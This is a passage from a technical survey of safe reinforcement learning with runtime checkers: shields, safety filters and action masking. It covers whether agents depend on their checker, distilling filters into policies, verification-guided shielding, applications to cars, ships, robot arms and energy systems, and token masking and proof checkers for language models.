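Developers can recover the usual convergence guarantee if they stop updating the checker at some point, but the checker will then keep blocking any safe actions it still blocked then.

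As data accumulate, the estimates used by Brorholt and colleagues approach the true probabilities, but only for transitions that the agent keeps visiting. A strict checker can prevent those visits, so it may not converge by itself.

REVEL comes with a convergence result for a checker that keeps changing. After T rounds, the average cost of its fallback policies exceeds that of the best one by an amount of the order of

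σ√(1/T + e) + β + Lζ

Here σ measures the noise in the updates, e the error in building each new fallback, β the bias from sampling, and L how sharply the cost can curve, while ζ bounds the probability that the shield intervenes. More training reduces only the 1/T term, so frequent interventions can leave a permanent gap. The proof also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which means it has no misleading local optima. This is not generally true in reinforcement learning.

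Updating the checker can also be dangerous. Suppose the car is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, which is safe if it can brake at 5 m/s². If new data lower the braking estimate to 4 m/s², the updated checker finds no acceptable action. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest an optional test that accepts a new safe set only if it contains the old one. This stops noise from shrinking the set, but it also keeps the checker from correcting a set that was too large.

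### Signs that the model no longer fits

If a model gives hard limits on what can happen, a single observation outside them proves the model wrong. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the model monitors described earlier to look for such observations by comparing successive measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops such monitors for systems whose sensors reveal the state only partly. A monitor may detect an error too late to prevent a crash, as in the earlier example of the weak brakes.

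When a model of the environment assigns probabilities to events, one unlikely event doesn't show that the model is wrong, so developers have to compare predicted frequencies with observed ones. They should also check recent data separately, because older data can hide a change. If a drone met gusts on 10% of its first 10,000 moves and on 30% of the next 100, the overall average would be only 10.2%, but the recent increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

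Conditions may also have changed if a trained agent suddenly needs more corrections, or if the shield more often finds no action that meets its threshold.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and repair the shield automatically. In their main example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The shield relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

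A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent. The software then weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If no shield can enforce the original rules under the weaker assumption, the software also weakens a rule. In this example, the pump no longer has to run when the water is high and methane is present.

In tests with ten random seeds, a fixed shield with both rules succeeded in every training episode but in no episode after the assumption failed. The adaptive shield succeeded in all of these episodes, with about the same reward. In a version of Seaquest where the submarine's oxygen began to drain twice as fast as the shield assumed, the fixed shield also failed, while the adaptive shield kept the oxygen from running out.

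Georgescu and colleagues measured success in the mine against the repaired rules, so the agent could leave the water high while methane was present and still get a perfect score. That priority is sensible here, but choosing which rule to relax is a safety decision. The software writes its rule changes in readable logic, so a developer could require a person to approve any weaker rule before the agent resumes.

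## Keeping or removing the checker after training

Once training ends, a developer can leave the checker in place or deploy the policy alone. Removing the checker saves computing time at every step. In a team of robots, it can also eliminate the need for a central computer that knows every robot's position. But the safety guarantee applied to the policy and the checker together, so it does not cover the policy alone, and the policy may rely on corrections that it will no longer receive.

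### Why a trained agent may need its checker

In the braking example, an agent trained with projection but no penalty for corrections may still propose accelerating at 2 m/s² at the end of training. The car has never crashed, but it will accelerate and hit the obstacle if the developer removes the checker.

The agent also lacks experience of near misses. If the checker keeps a robot at least 10 cm from every wall, the robot never practises turning away from a wall 5 cm away. Without the checker, a small error can bring it that close.

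Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call an agent dependent if it needs its checker to behave safely and successfully. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft under a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, then tested for dependence by running trained agents with and without the checker. *CBF-RL* reports the same test for a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table shows how often agents trained with PPO succeeded.

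| Task and training | Checker on | Checker off |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation, filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The same training method produced some docking agents that needed the checker and others that did not, depending on the random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Developers therefore have to test the particular agent they plan to deploy.

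In the navigation task, an agent trained with neither a filter nor a safety reward succeeded in 51.4% of tests. The agent trained with only a filter did worse than that once the filter was removed. An agent trained with only the safety reward reached 91.9%, almost as high as the one trained with both. The filter prevented collisions during training, but nearly all of the improvement in acting without it came from the reward.

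Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that agents trained with a penalty for violations and no checker were consistently among the best when tested without a checker. A developer who trains in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and plans to deploy without a checker may have little reason to train with one.

### Distilling a filter into the policy

Training on real robots requires a checker, even if it is too slow to use afterwards. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, by Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, deals with this problem for teams of robots that must not collide. Their filter constrains every pair of robots, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 ms, about a third of the 50 ms between actions, and it needs every robot's position and proposed action. The trained policy alone takes 0.6 ms per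 robot and uses only what that robot can sense.

The method teaches the policy to choose the actions that the filter would have chosen:

1. The robots train with the central filter on. It uses projection to make their joint action satisfy every control barrier condition.
2. The critic learns from the executed actions alone, through a method called implicit Q-learning. Algorithms such as SAC ask the critic to rate new proposals, including unsafe ones whose consequences the filter has hidden. Implicit Q-learning never does this. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that the critic rates above average for the situation.
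3. Alongside step 2, the software invents dangerous situations, for instance by placing robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle or each other and moving them closer. A simple controller proposes an action that heads for the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the result. No robot executes these actions, so they cannot cause a collision.
4. After training, each robot runs the policy without the filter.

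Gadipudi and colleagues tested step 3, the distillation, by training three simulated robots to cross a circle with four obstacles in the middle. They then ran the same policies, without retraining, in teams of 16 robots with two obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes with at least one collision when the filter was off, over 300 episodes per entry.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
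|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions prevented most collisions among three robots but did not help in crowds, which the training data did not include. Distillation made the larger difference. Distillation alone was the safest option for 16 robots, but it only imitates a simple controller with a filter. With distillation alone, 92.6% of the 16 robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% with the full method.

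Testing under training conditions could not show how far this safety extended. With three robots, the full method had no collisions at any of the four distillation weights tested. At the default weight, teams of up to eight robots also had no collisions. With 16 robots, the collision rate ranged from 36% at the lowest weight to 1.3% at the highest, while the share of goals reached hardly changed.

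The safety reward from *CBF-RL* worked less well here. With three robots and four obstacles, agents trained with it collided in 44% of episodes, and only 11% of robots reached their goals. The reward penalises a robot for approaching anything, and every route through a crowded crossing takes it towards another robot or an obstacle.

Gadipudi and colleagues also flew their policies on small drones, and 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other.

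### What guarantee remains

With the filter on, a robot that sets its velocity directly can never collide, as long as the model is right. Without it, safety depends on how closely the policy imitates the filter. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action violates the barrier condition, and let h be the distance that remains before the robot enters its safety margin. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that after a time step Δt

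h(t + 1) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(t) − Δt · ν(t)

where α is the constant in the barrier condition. If the robot has entered the margin, h is negative. The first term then moves h back towards zero, while the second pushes it further down. If ν never exceeds some value ν_max, h never falls below −ν_max/α, however long the robot runs.

In the experiments, α was 3 per second and the margin around obstacles was 7.5 cm. A policy whose violations never exceed 0.15 m/s therefore enters the margin by at most 5 cm. Keeping violations below any limit under 0.225 m/s rules out a collision.

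Nobody knows the largest violation over all the states a robot might reach. Training measures only the average violation over the states used for distillation. The paper converts this average into an upper limit on the probability of a collision at each step, assuming that the deployed robots do not visit any kind of state much more often than the distillation did.

The resulting limit can be loose. With the values measured for a five-robot policy, it is roughly 4% per step for an obstacle. The limit for a whole run is this figure times the number of steps, so it exceeds 100% after about 25 steps. In tests, the policy collided in only 0.7% of episodes.

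The policies in the table have an even weaker guarantee, because those robots control their acceleration and cannot change speed instantly. Their proof includes an error term that can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests. Even after 300 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 1%. In teams of 16, the robots met situations unlike those used for distillation, and their typical violation rose from 0.06 to 0.50 m/s².

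### Training and deploying with the same filter

The optimality theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* applies only if the filter stays on after training. With the filter on, an agent can keep proposing unsafe actions without any loss of safety or return, so its dependence on the filter matters only if the filter fails.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line first and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. Then they trained the playing policies with the filter on and kept it on during matches.

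The policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their simulated games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The best of four methods that trained without a filter, which included penalties and constrained optimisation, won 56.0%.

Adding the filter to the other methods for the matches but not during training raised their safe rates by up to 22 percentage points and changed their win rates by at most 7 points. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods, in one case from 68.1% to 46.0%. These policies had not learned to work with a filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to override.

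Wu and colleagues also extend the optimality theorem to two players. Suppose both have ideal filters and neither can do better by changing what it proposes. Then neither could do better with any other safe policy, because an ideal filter would have let that policy through unchanged. The theorem does not cover opponents who play unsafely. The tests included such opponents, and the strongest opponent beat the filtered policy by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods.

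On a real robot against a human opponent, the filtered policy succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences. The next-best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences. With so few rounds, this difference is only weak evidence that the filtered policy is better.

The filter was a neural network without a hard guarantee, and violations still occurred in one game in ten. The comparison also did not include the filtered policy with its filter off, so it is unknown how much the policy depends on the filter. If it is as dependent as some of the docking agents, a crash in the filter program could disable the whole robot. A system that keeps its checker therefore needs a plan for when the checker fails. A car, for instance, could brake whenever the checker does not respond in time.

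### Running the checker only where it is needed

A developer can also verify the finished policy and keep the checker only for situations where verification fails. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to steer past obstacles and selected the five best, none of which collided in 100 random trials. For each of the five, a neural network verifier, which can prove a statement about a network for every input in a given range, still found inputs that would make the agent act unsafely.

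A shield prevented all collisions but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. To reduce this cost, Corsi and colleagues did the following:

1. They divided the range of possible inputs into boxes and sampled inputs from each. If a box contained both safe and unsafe behaviour, the software could split it further.
2. The verifier checked every box that looked safe. If it found an unsafe input, the box counted as unsafe.
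3. They merged the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per policy, into fewer and larger ones that software can search quickly. The larger boxes include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. During operation, the policy acted alone in the verified boxes, and the shield checked its actions everywhere else.

The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and total computing time fell by 41% to 65% compared with a shield that was always on. In a second task, where a robot navigated without a map, computing time fell by 21% to 71%. The researchers skipped step 2 there to save time, so the guarantee for that task is only probabilistic, based on sampling. Verification took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster. The proof covers one fixed network, so any further training requires a new proof.

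Verifiers can handle only small networks, which excludes the large vision and language models that now control some robots. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the policy in two. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction and passes 12 to 128 numbers, each limited to the range −1 to 1, to a small network. The small network combines these with direct measurements, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action.

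The verifier looks for regions where the small network acts safely no matter what numbers the large model sends, so a misread instruction cannot invalidate the result. The shield covers the remaining regions. In three simulated tasks, the robots never broke a safety rule and the shield rarely changed an action. The verification relies on sampling, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The method also works only for rules that depend on the direct measurements. For example, it cannot verify a rule about wet floors if the robot's only sensor is a laser scanner that detects walls.

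How often the shield has to run depends on the size of the unverified region and how often the policy visits it. If 5% of the input range is unverified and the policy visits all inputs equally often, the shield runs on 5% of steps. If the policy visits some inputs ten times as often as average, the shield may run on up to 50% of steps.

### How to decide

If the checker runs fast enough, keeping it is the natural default, because removing it gives up the guarantee. The following steps show whether a developer can keep it, and what removing it would require:

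1. Measure the checker's running time on the hardware that will run it, and compare the slowest cases with the control deadline. An average of 17 ms is not enough for a 50 ms deadline if the worst case takes 60.
2. In a simulator, test each trained agent from the same starting states with the checker on and off. Include conditions harder than those in training, such as larger teams. A clear drop in success or safety means that the agent is dependent.
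3. Count the proposals that the checker rejects. If a filter leaves safe actions unchanged and rejects nothing during a run, the run would have been the same without it. So if the filter intervenes in 3 of 1,000 runs, removing it would have changed only those three. A developer can collect this figure on the real machine with the filter on. In the simulator, the checker can also record what it would have rejected while it is off, which reveals near misses in runs that ended well.
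4. If the agent is dependent and the checker has to go, retrain with a penalty for corrections, distil the filter into the policy, or withdraw the checker gradually, as Carr and colleagues did. Then repeat the tests.
5. Verify the final policy separately before removing the checker, since 100 trials without a collision did not reveal the unsafe inputs in the five agents above. If the verifier can prove only some regions safe, keep the checker for the others.

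If the policy is too large to verify and the checker is too slow to run, the developer can simplify one of them or reduce the risk by other means, such as lowering the speed limit to leave more time between actions.

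## Vehicles, ships, robots and energy systems

Most of the rules so far have been simple limits, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle. Vehicles that share space with people must also follow traffic law, which determines who has to give way. A checker without right-of-way rules can keep a car safe but leave it waiting at an intersection.

### Cars on motorways and at intersections

Krasowski's 2024 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, presents one checker for motorways and one for urban intersections. Both require that the car never cause a collision. They use a model of the area that each other vehicle could occupy in the near future.

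The agent chooses between decisions such as changing lane and staying in lane, and a planner turns each decision into a path. A decision passes the check if its path avoids the areas that other vehicles could reach and keeps the car in an invariant set. The software masks all other decisions. If none passes, a fallback takes over, either a cautious cruise controller or a braking manoeuvre.

In simulations with recorded traffic, the motorway agent caused no collisions. It learned faster than an agent without a checker but reached its destination slightly less often.

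The intersection experiments used data from three intersections in Germany. With a check on lane changes and following distances, the agent had fewer collisions and reached its goal more often, but this check didn't cover crossing traffic. With a further check for crossing traffic, the agent no longer caused any collisions, but it reached its goal far less often because it waited until the intersection was certain to stay clear.

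Suppose the car needs 6 seconds to cross, and another car on a side road is 100 m away at 10 m/s. The other car would arrive in 10 seconds at a steady speed, but in 5.5 seconds if it accelerated at 3 m/s². A checker that allows for this acceleration makes the car wait. If the car has right of way and the checker can assume that other drivers respect it, the car can go.

Krasowski attributes the drop to the missing right-of-way rules. Using the method on real roads would also require a model of pedestrians and cyclists, the remaining traffic rules, faster software, and a fallback that can react more sharply when another driver breaks the rules.

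### Turning a rule for ships into a formula

Krasowski expects safe autonomy to arrive earlier at sea than on the road, because ships have fewer traffic rules and move more slowly. The rules for avoiding collisions come from a 1972 convention known as the COLREGS. When two motor ships are on course to collide, their duties depend on how they are approaching each other. If their paths cross or one is overtaking the other, one ship must give way and the other must hold its course and speed. If they meet head-on, both must turn right.

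Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote these rules in temporal logic. For a ship that has to give way in a crossing, the formula has the form

G(persistent crossing → (F[0, 130] turn ∧ F[60, 200] no collision course))

G again means "at every step", and F[0, 130] means "at some point in the next 130 seconds". So whenever a persistent crossing begins, the ship must make its turn within 130 seconds and be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds after the crossing begins.

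Each term in the formula has its own definition:

- **Crossing** means that the other ship is in a certain sector around the agent's ship, is heading in a certain range of directions, and would collide with it within 420 seconds if both held their course and speed.
- **Persistent** means that the crossing would last at least 60 seconds, which is how long a human officer would need to judge the situation.
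- **Turn** means a change of heading of at least 20°, so that the other crew can see that the ship is giving way.

Krasowski and Althoff chose these numbers themselves, because a rule written for sailors leaves such judgements to the crew. They had tested an earlier version of the formulas on about 500 recorded encounters off the US coast, and most of the ships complied. This suggests the formulas are not unreasonably strict, but it can't show whether they are too lenient.

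### Turning the formula into permitted manoeuvres

The model of the agent's ship has four variables: two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. The checker first determines which rule applies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that at most one of the encounter rules can apply at a time when there are only two ships. If the agent's ship has to hold its course, the checker permits only that action. If it has to give way, the checker searches for manoeuvres:

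1. It selects the turns that change the heading by at least 20° within 40 seconds. A turning rate of 0.012 radians per second is enough, since it gives 28°.
2. It simulates each turn for 40 seconds and assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed. The manoeuvre passes if the ships stay apart, with a safety margin, and are no longer on a collision course at the end.
3. If the manoeuvre fails, the checker extends it by another 40 seconds, either with more of the same turn or with an action that keeps or increases the speed. The search ends when a manoeuvre passes or reaches 200 seconds.

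The agent may then choose any turn that begins a successful manoeuvre. Masking removes the rest.

A separate emergency check covers ships that ignore the rules. It assumes only that the other ship travels no faster than 10 m/s and accelerates at no more than 0.045 m/s² in any direction. Over the three minutes the check looks ahead, that acceleration could move the other ship about 730 m from its predicted position. If the two ships could meet within that time, an emergency controller takes over and usually steers behind the other ship.

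### What the checker did to goal-reaching and violations

Krasowski and Althoff used PPO to train agents to steer a simulated container ship 175 m long. They generated 2,000 dangerous encounters and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. They trained three kinds of agent, with ten copies of each. The first received penalties for collisions but not for breaking traffic rules, the second also received a reward term based on the traffic rules, and the third trained with both the rule reward and the checker. They also tested the first two kinds with a checker added only after training, and ran all the agents on 49 encounters from recorded traffic.

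| Agent | Goal reached | Collisions | Rule violations per episode | Goal reached, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, no checker | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% |
| Rule reward, no checker | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% |
| Collision penalty, checker added later | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% |
| Rule reward, checker added later | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% |
| Rule reward, trained with checker | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% |

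Training with the checker eliminated collisions with a modest loss of performance. The agent reached its goal about 4 percentage points less often than the best unchecked agent, and its average episode lasted 647 seconds instead of 544. Adding the checker after training roughly halved the success rate, probably because the avoidance manoeuvres took the ship into situations that the agent had rarely encountered.

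Adding the checker late did little harm in the recorded encounters, which were less dangerous. The three checked agents showed no statistically significant differences in how often they reached their goals. Training with the checker therefore seems to matter mainly in difficult encounters.

Rule violations are zero by design because the checker enforces the formulas that define a violation, but the absence of collisions is an experimental result. The COLREGS require a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk but don't define how, so Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that their emergency controller always succeeds. They also tuned the time limits by hand and leave to future work a proof that the rules can always be satisfied.

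The biggest limitation for real use is the restriction to two ships. With three, the COLREGS can require a ship to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for the other, and they don't specify which duty comes first. The tests also assumed open water and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed.

### Ships without a hard guarantee

Developers can also use the formulas in training without a gate. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) penalised rule violations and trained the agent on hard cases. In each round, an optimiser searched for movements of another ship that would make the agent's current policy break a rule. The other ship had to obey the rules itself, so any violation was the agent's fault.

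In random test scenarios, this raised compliance from 78% to about 90% of the encounters in which the agent had to give way. But the agent reached its goal in only about 45% of episodes, down from 75%. In scenarios from the adversarial search, compliance rose from 36% to 72–73%. The method found and reduced many failures, but it left far more violations than a gate would allow.

Müller and colleagues also show that compliance rates can easily mislead. When they included episodes in which no give-way rule applied, every agent complied in over 95% of the random scenarios, even the agent that broke the rules in a fifth of its actual encounters.

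A mask does not always guarantee safety either. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer through crowded coastal waters by choosing among 18 headings. The mask removes headings that would lead to a collision within a short time, such as five control steps. But it assumes the ship moves in a straight line at the chosen heading, ignoring a real vessel's inertia.

In simulation, the masked agent reached its goal in 93% of runs along a coastline and 90% in a port. Agents that received similar safety information through the reward did so in 77% and 83% of runs on the coast, and 47% and 77% in the port. The mask also roughly halved the number of training steps. The comparison used only three training seeds and ten test runs per scenario, but the advantage in the port was large.

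Cui and colleagues then ran the policy on a 17-ton vessel at sea, at 10 knots and with an operator ready to take over. The surrounding traffic was real, but the coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the vessel's digital map. The full policy completed its trials without a collision. A version with no memory of earlier observations steered erratically and had collisions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the mask offers only partial protection.

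### Why a safe robot keeps stopping

A robot arm that works beside a person has a simpler fallback than a ship, because it can stop. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a shield that requires the robot to stop before it could touch the person. The shield's model includes the space the robot will occupy and all the space the person could reach, with allowances for measurement errors and delays.

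Each of the agent's actions lasts several short control steps. Before each step, the shield checks whether the robot could take that step and then brake to a stop without entering the space that the person could reach by then. If the check fails, the robot follows the last braking plan that passed.

This is safe but can make the robot stop repeatedly. Suppose an action lasts ten steps and would move the robot's hand 40 cm towards a person. If the first six steps pass the check and the seventh fails, the robot brakes mid-movement. The agent then proposes a similar movement, and the robot may soon brake again. Each stop causes a delay, and abrupt braking is unpleasant for people nearby and strains the machine.

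Penalising the stops did not solve the problem. In a navigation task where a simulated robot has to reach buttons, a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the shield changed nothing, while 0.1 made the agent avoid the shield but do worse at the task. A small constant penalty had worked well in the earlier pendulum and drone benchmark, but here the goal may lie beyond an obstacle, so keeping away from obstacles hurts the agent's performance more.

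### Acting before the shield has to

Thumm and colleagues propose two methods that check the entire action before it begins. Both bring the robot to a full stop at the end of the proposed movement and test whether the whole path, including the stop, stays clear of the person. The original shield remains active, so a failure of the new methods can't make the robot unsafe.

**Proactive replacement** tries random actions until one passes the longer test. If it finds none within a fixed number of attempts, the robot executes a neutral action, such as not moving its target.

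**Proactive projection** keeps the direction of the proposed movement where it can. It draws a line from the robot's current position p₀ to the position p_V where the robot would come to rest:

g(α) = p₀ + α(p_V − p₀)

It then looks for the largest α between 0 and 1 that keeps the robot clear of the person along the whole path. If the line is 40 cm long and the space the person could reach begins after 25 cm, α is 0.625 and the robot's hand moves 25 cm. The software also tests the new path and shortens it further if necessary. If the robot's hand is already inside that space, the method moves it to the nearest point outside.

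The longer test rejects some movements that the step-by-step shield would have allowed to finish, because a person can move further during a whole action than during a single step.

Thumm and colleagues first tested the methods in simulated navigation tasks, with ten training seeds each. Proactive projection greatly reduced the number of emergency stops and lowered reward only slightly. Proactive replacement helped less, because random sampling often failed to find an acceptable action.

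They then trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach a target near a person whose movements came from recordings. With only the original shield, the arm made an emergency stop on up to 7.5% of steps at the start of training and on 2.5% after it. Both new methods reduced the 2.5% to about 0.25%, which is one stop instead of ten in a 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce performance in this task, and projection reduced it slightly. So the better method depends on how easily a random action can pass the test.

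The researchers also tried constrained learning, which automatically adjusts the penalty during training to limit the number of stops. On the arm, even extensive tuning did not produce an agent that both performed well and stopped less often.

Agents trained with the new methods also moved more smoothly and stopped less often on a real robot arm, but the evidence for this is a video demonstration without measured rates. The people in the training recordings did not react to the robot, whereas a real colleague might step back or reach around it.

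### Batteries and heating

In energy systems, the rule is often a range for a quantity such as stored charge or room temperature. Suppose a household battery holds 8 kWh and must stay between 1 and 9 kWh. Once an hour, the agent sets the power anywhere from discharging at 4 kW to charging at 4 kW. Ignoring losses, the checker accepts any setting from discharging at 4 kW to charging at 1 kW. It only needs to check one step ahead because leaving the battery idle is always safe.

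Heating requires more foresight. Suppose a room must not fall below 20 °C, and its heat pump can warm it by 1 °C an hour. On a very cold night the room loses up to 1.5 °C an hour, so it can cool by 0.5 °C an hour even with the pump at full power. If the cold could last four hours, the room must be at least 22 °C when it begins. The checker has to start heating early, which costs money unnecessarily if the night turns out to be mild. A better weather forecast would reduce this cost without weakening the rule.

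Krasowski and Althoff list power systems and driving as common applications of masking. However, a valid check does not ensure that an agent runs the system cheaply. In the household experiments by Walter and colleagues, the return depended heavily on the combination of intervention and learning algorithm.

### Small models, fallbacks and fault

In all these applications, the safety model is much smaller than the task. The container ship's policy receives 27 numbers, but the checker needs only each ship's position, heading and speed. The policy in *Sim2Sea* also receives an image of its surroundings, which the mask does not use. The vehicle in the lane-keeping test by Yun and colleagues has only three state variables, yet a dense test of its fallback used a grid of 4.9 million points. Checking everything the policy can observe would be far harder.

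A good fallback matters just as much. In the lane-keeping test, the set of states from which the vehicle could return to safety was about 40% larger with a learned fallback than with a hand-designed one, which gave the agent more room to follow its path. Without a fallback, the guarantee fails. In the button task, for instance, a button can become the wrong one while the robot is touching it, so even a stationary robot can break the rule. Thumm and colleagues therefore did not use the shield to block presses of wrong buttons, and their agents still pressed some.

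Rules about fault limit which actions by others the checker must account for, but the guarantee then depends on other people obeying the law. The ship therefore also has an emergency check that does not assume they will. Where the law is incomplete, as when three ships meet, better software alone cannot fill the gap, because someone first has to decide who should give way.

A hard guarantee from the first step should also allow a machine to learn in the real world, which avoids simulator errors. However, the vessel in *Sim2Sea* and the robot arm learned entirely in simulation, so their hardware trials tested finished policies, not the safety of training on a physical machine. Krasowski also reports hardware tests on a small racing car and a mobile robot, which showed that the checks could run in real time. Krasowski calls for more tests on machines with more variables and faster control,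 partly because the dissertation's methods assume that the check takes no time.

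## Training language models against proof checkers

A language model also acts in steps, writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A formal check can apply to each token, each step of a proof, or the finished proof or program.

Checks that run later in the writing process can cover more. After every token, software can check whether the text could still become a valid program, but it can't check whether the program sorts a list correctly until the program is complete. Token checks usually block invalid tokens, while checks on steps and finished work mostly supply a reward.

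### Checking each token

Masking works for tokens as it did for the car with four possible accelerations. The software removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model chooses among three tokens. The table shows the model's probabilities for two questions.

| Token | Question 1 | Question 1, masked | Question 2 | Question 2, masked |
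|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maybe" | 60% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| "yes" | 30% | 75% | 1.5% | 75% |
| "no" | 10% | 25% | 0.5% | 25% |

The model gave the allowed tokens a total probability of 40% on the first question and only 2% on the second. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this total the feasible mass and notes that masking changes the model's distribution most when the feasible mass is small. After masking, the results for the two questions look alike, even though the model had given "yes" very little probability on the second.

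Masking one token at a time also distorts the probabilities of whole texts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example with strings of three digits, each 0 or 1. The model assigns the same probability to all eight strings, and the rule requires exactly one 1. Three strings qualify (001, 010 and 100), so each should have a probability of 1/3. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so half of all outputs start with 1. The only valid string that starts with 1 is 100, so it gets a probability of 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each.

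Masking divides the probability of a valid text by the feasible mass at every step. The string 100 has a probability of 1/8 before masking, and its feasible masses are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so masking raises its probability to 1/2. The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a rule that allows 17 strings of five digits, only one of which starts with 0. Masking gives that string a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

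A grammar mask keeps the model from getting stuck, because it allows a token only if some valid text can follow, but it ignores how good that text is. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that ranks "great" or "huge" highest as the next word, though the grammar forbids both. The model picks "real" from the remaining words and ends up with "real disaster", when the correct output was "major success".

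### Training with the mask on

Tuccio and colleagues train the model with the mask on so that it learns to avoid such traps. For each input, the model writes three masked outputs, and a search that follows several candidate texts at once adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output by how probable the output is given the input and how probable the input is given the output. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group, and it needs no correct answers written by people.

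The scores and the updates both use the probabilities from before masking. With the masked probabilities, "yes" would count as a 75% answer to the second question above, although the model gave it 1.5%. Ignoring the mask in the update made learning worse in the continuous-control experiments by Stolz and colleagues, but the aim here is different: to make the model depend less on the mask. Raising the unmasked probability of good outputs should do this, because it also takes probability away from forbidden tokens.

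The three test tasks were translating English into a written form of sign language, classifying research abstracts, and finding names in text. The table gives scores for the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, and higher scores are better. All versions used the mask.

| Training | Translation | Classification | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| Output probability only | 45.6 | 28.8 | 59.7 |
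| Input probability only | 55.4 | 30.9 | 54.8 |
| Both | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |

Across three model sizes, the combined reward improved every result, by 9.8 points on average. Either reward alone could make the model worse than it was before training. Rewarding only output probability favours generic text that leaves out much of the input. The grammar can't correct this because the mask makes every output valid, whether good or bad. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and a new grammar requires new training.

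*VAM* (2026) avoids masking. In its chess experiments, the prompt lists the allowed moves and the model answers freely. If the answer isn't on the list, the episode ends with a penalty. The recorded answers come from the model's own policy, which suits on-policy learning, but the model can still choose a forbidden move.

### Checking each proof step

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own language. A user builds a proof from short commands called tactics. For example, one tactic splits the goal "A and B" into two separate goals, which Lean then displays. Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't apply.

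Lean can accept a step that makes the proof impossible to finish. For example, a user proving "A or B" may choose to prove A, and Lean accepts this step even if only B is true. In this respect Lean resembles the naive check for the car, which looked only one step ahead. The consequence is much milder in Lean, because the proof remains unfinished and the model can try another route.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis (Tan, 2026), recounts how this kind of training developed. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof became the first AI system to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs. It learned from its own successes and failures, using a proof checker to tell them apart, so nobody had to grade its attempts. DeepSeek-Prover used the same mechanism, and in 2025 Harmonic's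 Aristotle system reached the gold-medal standard.

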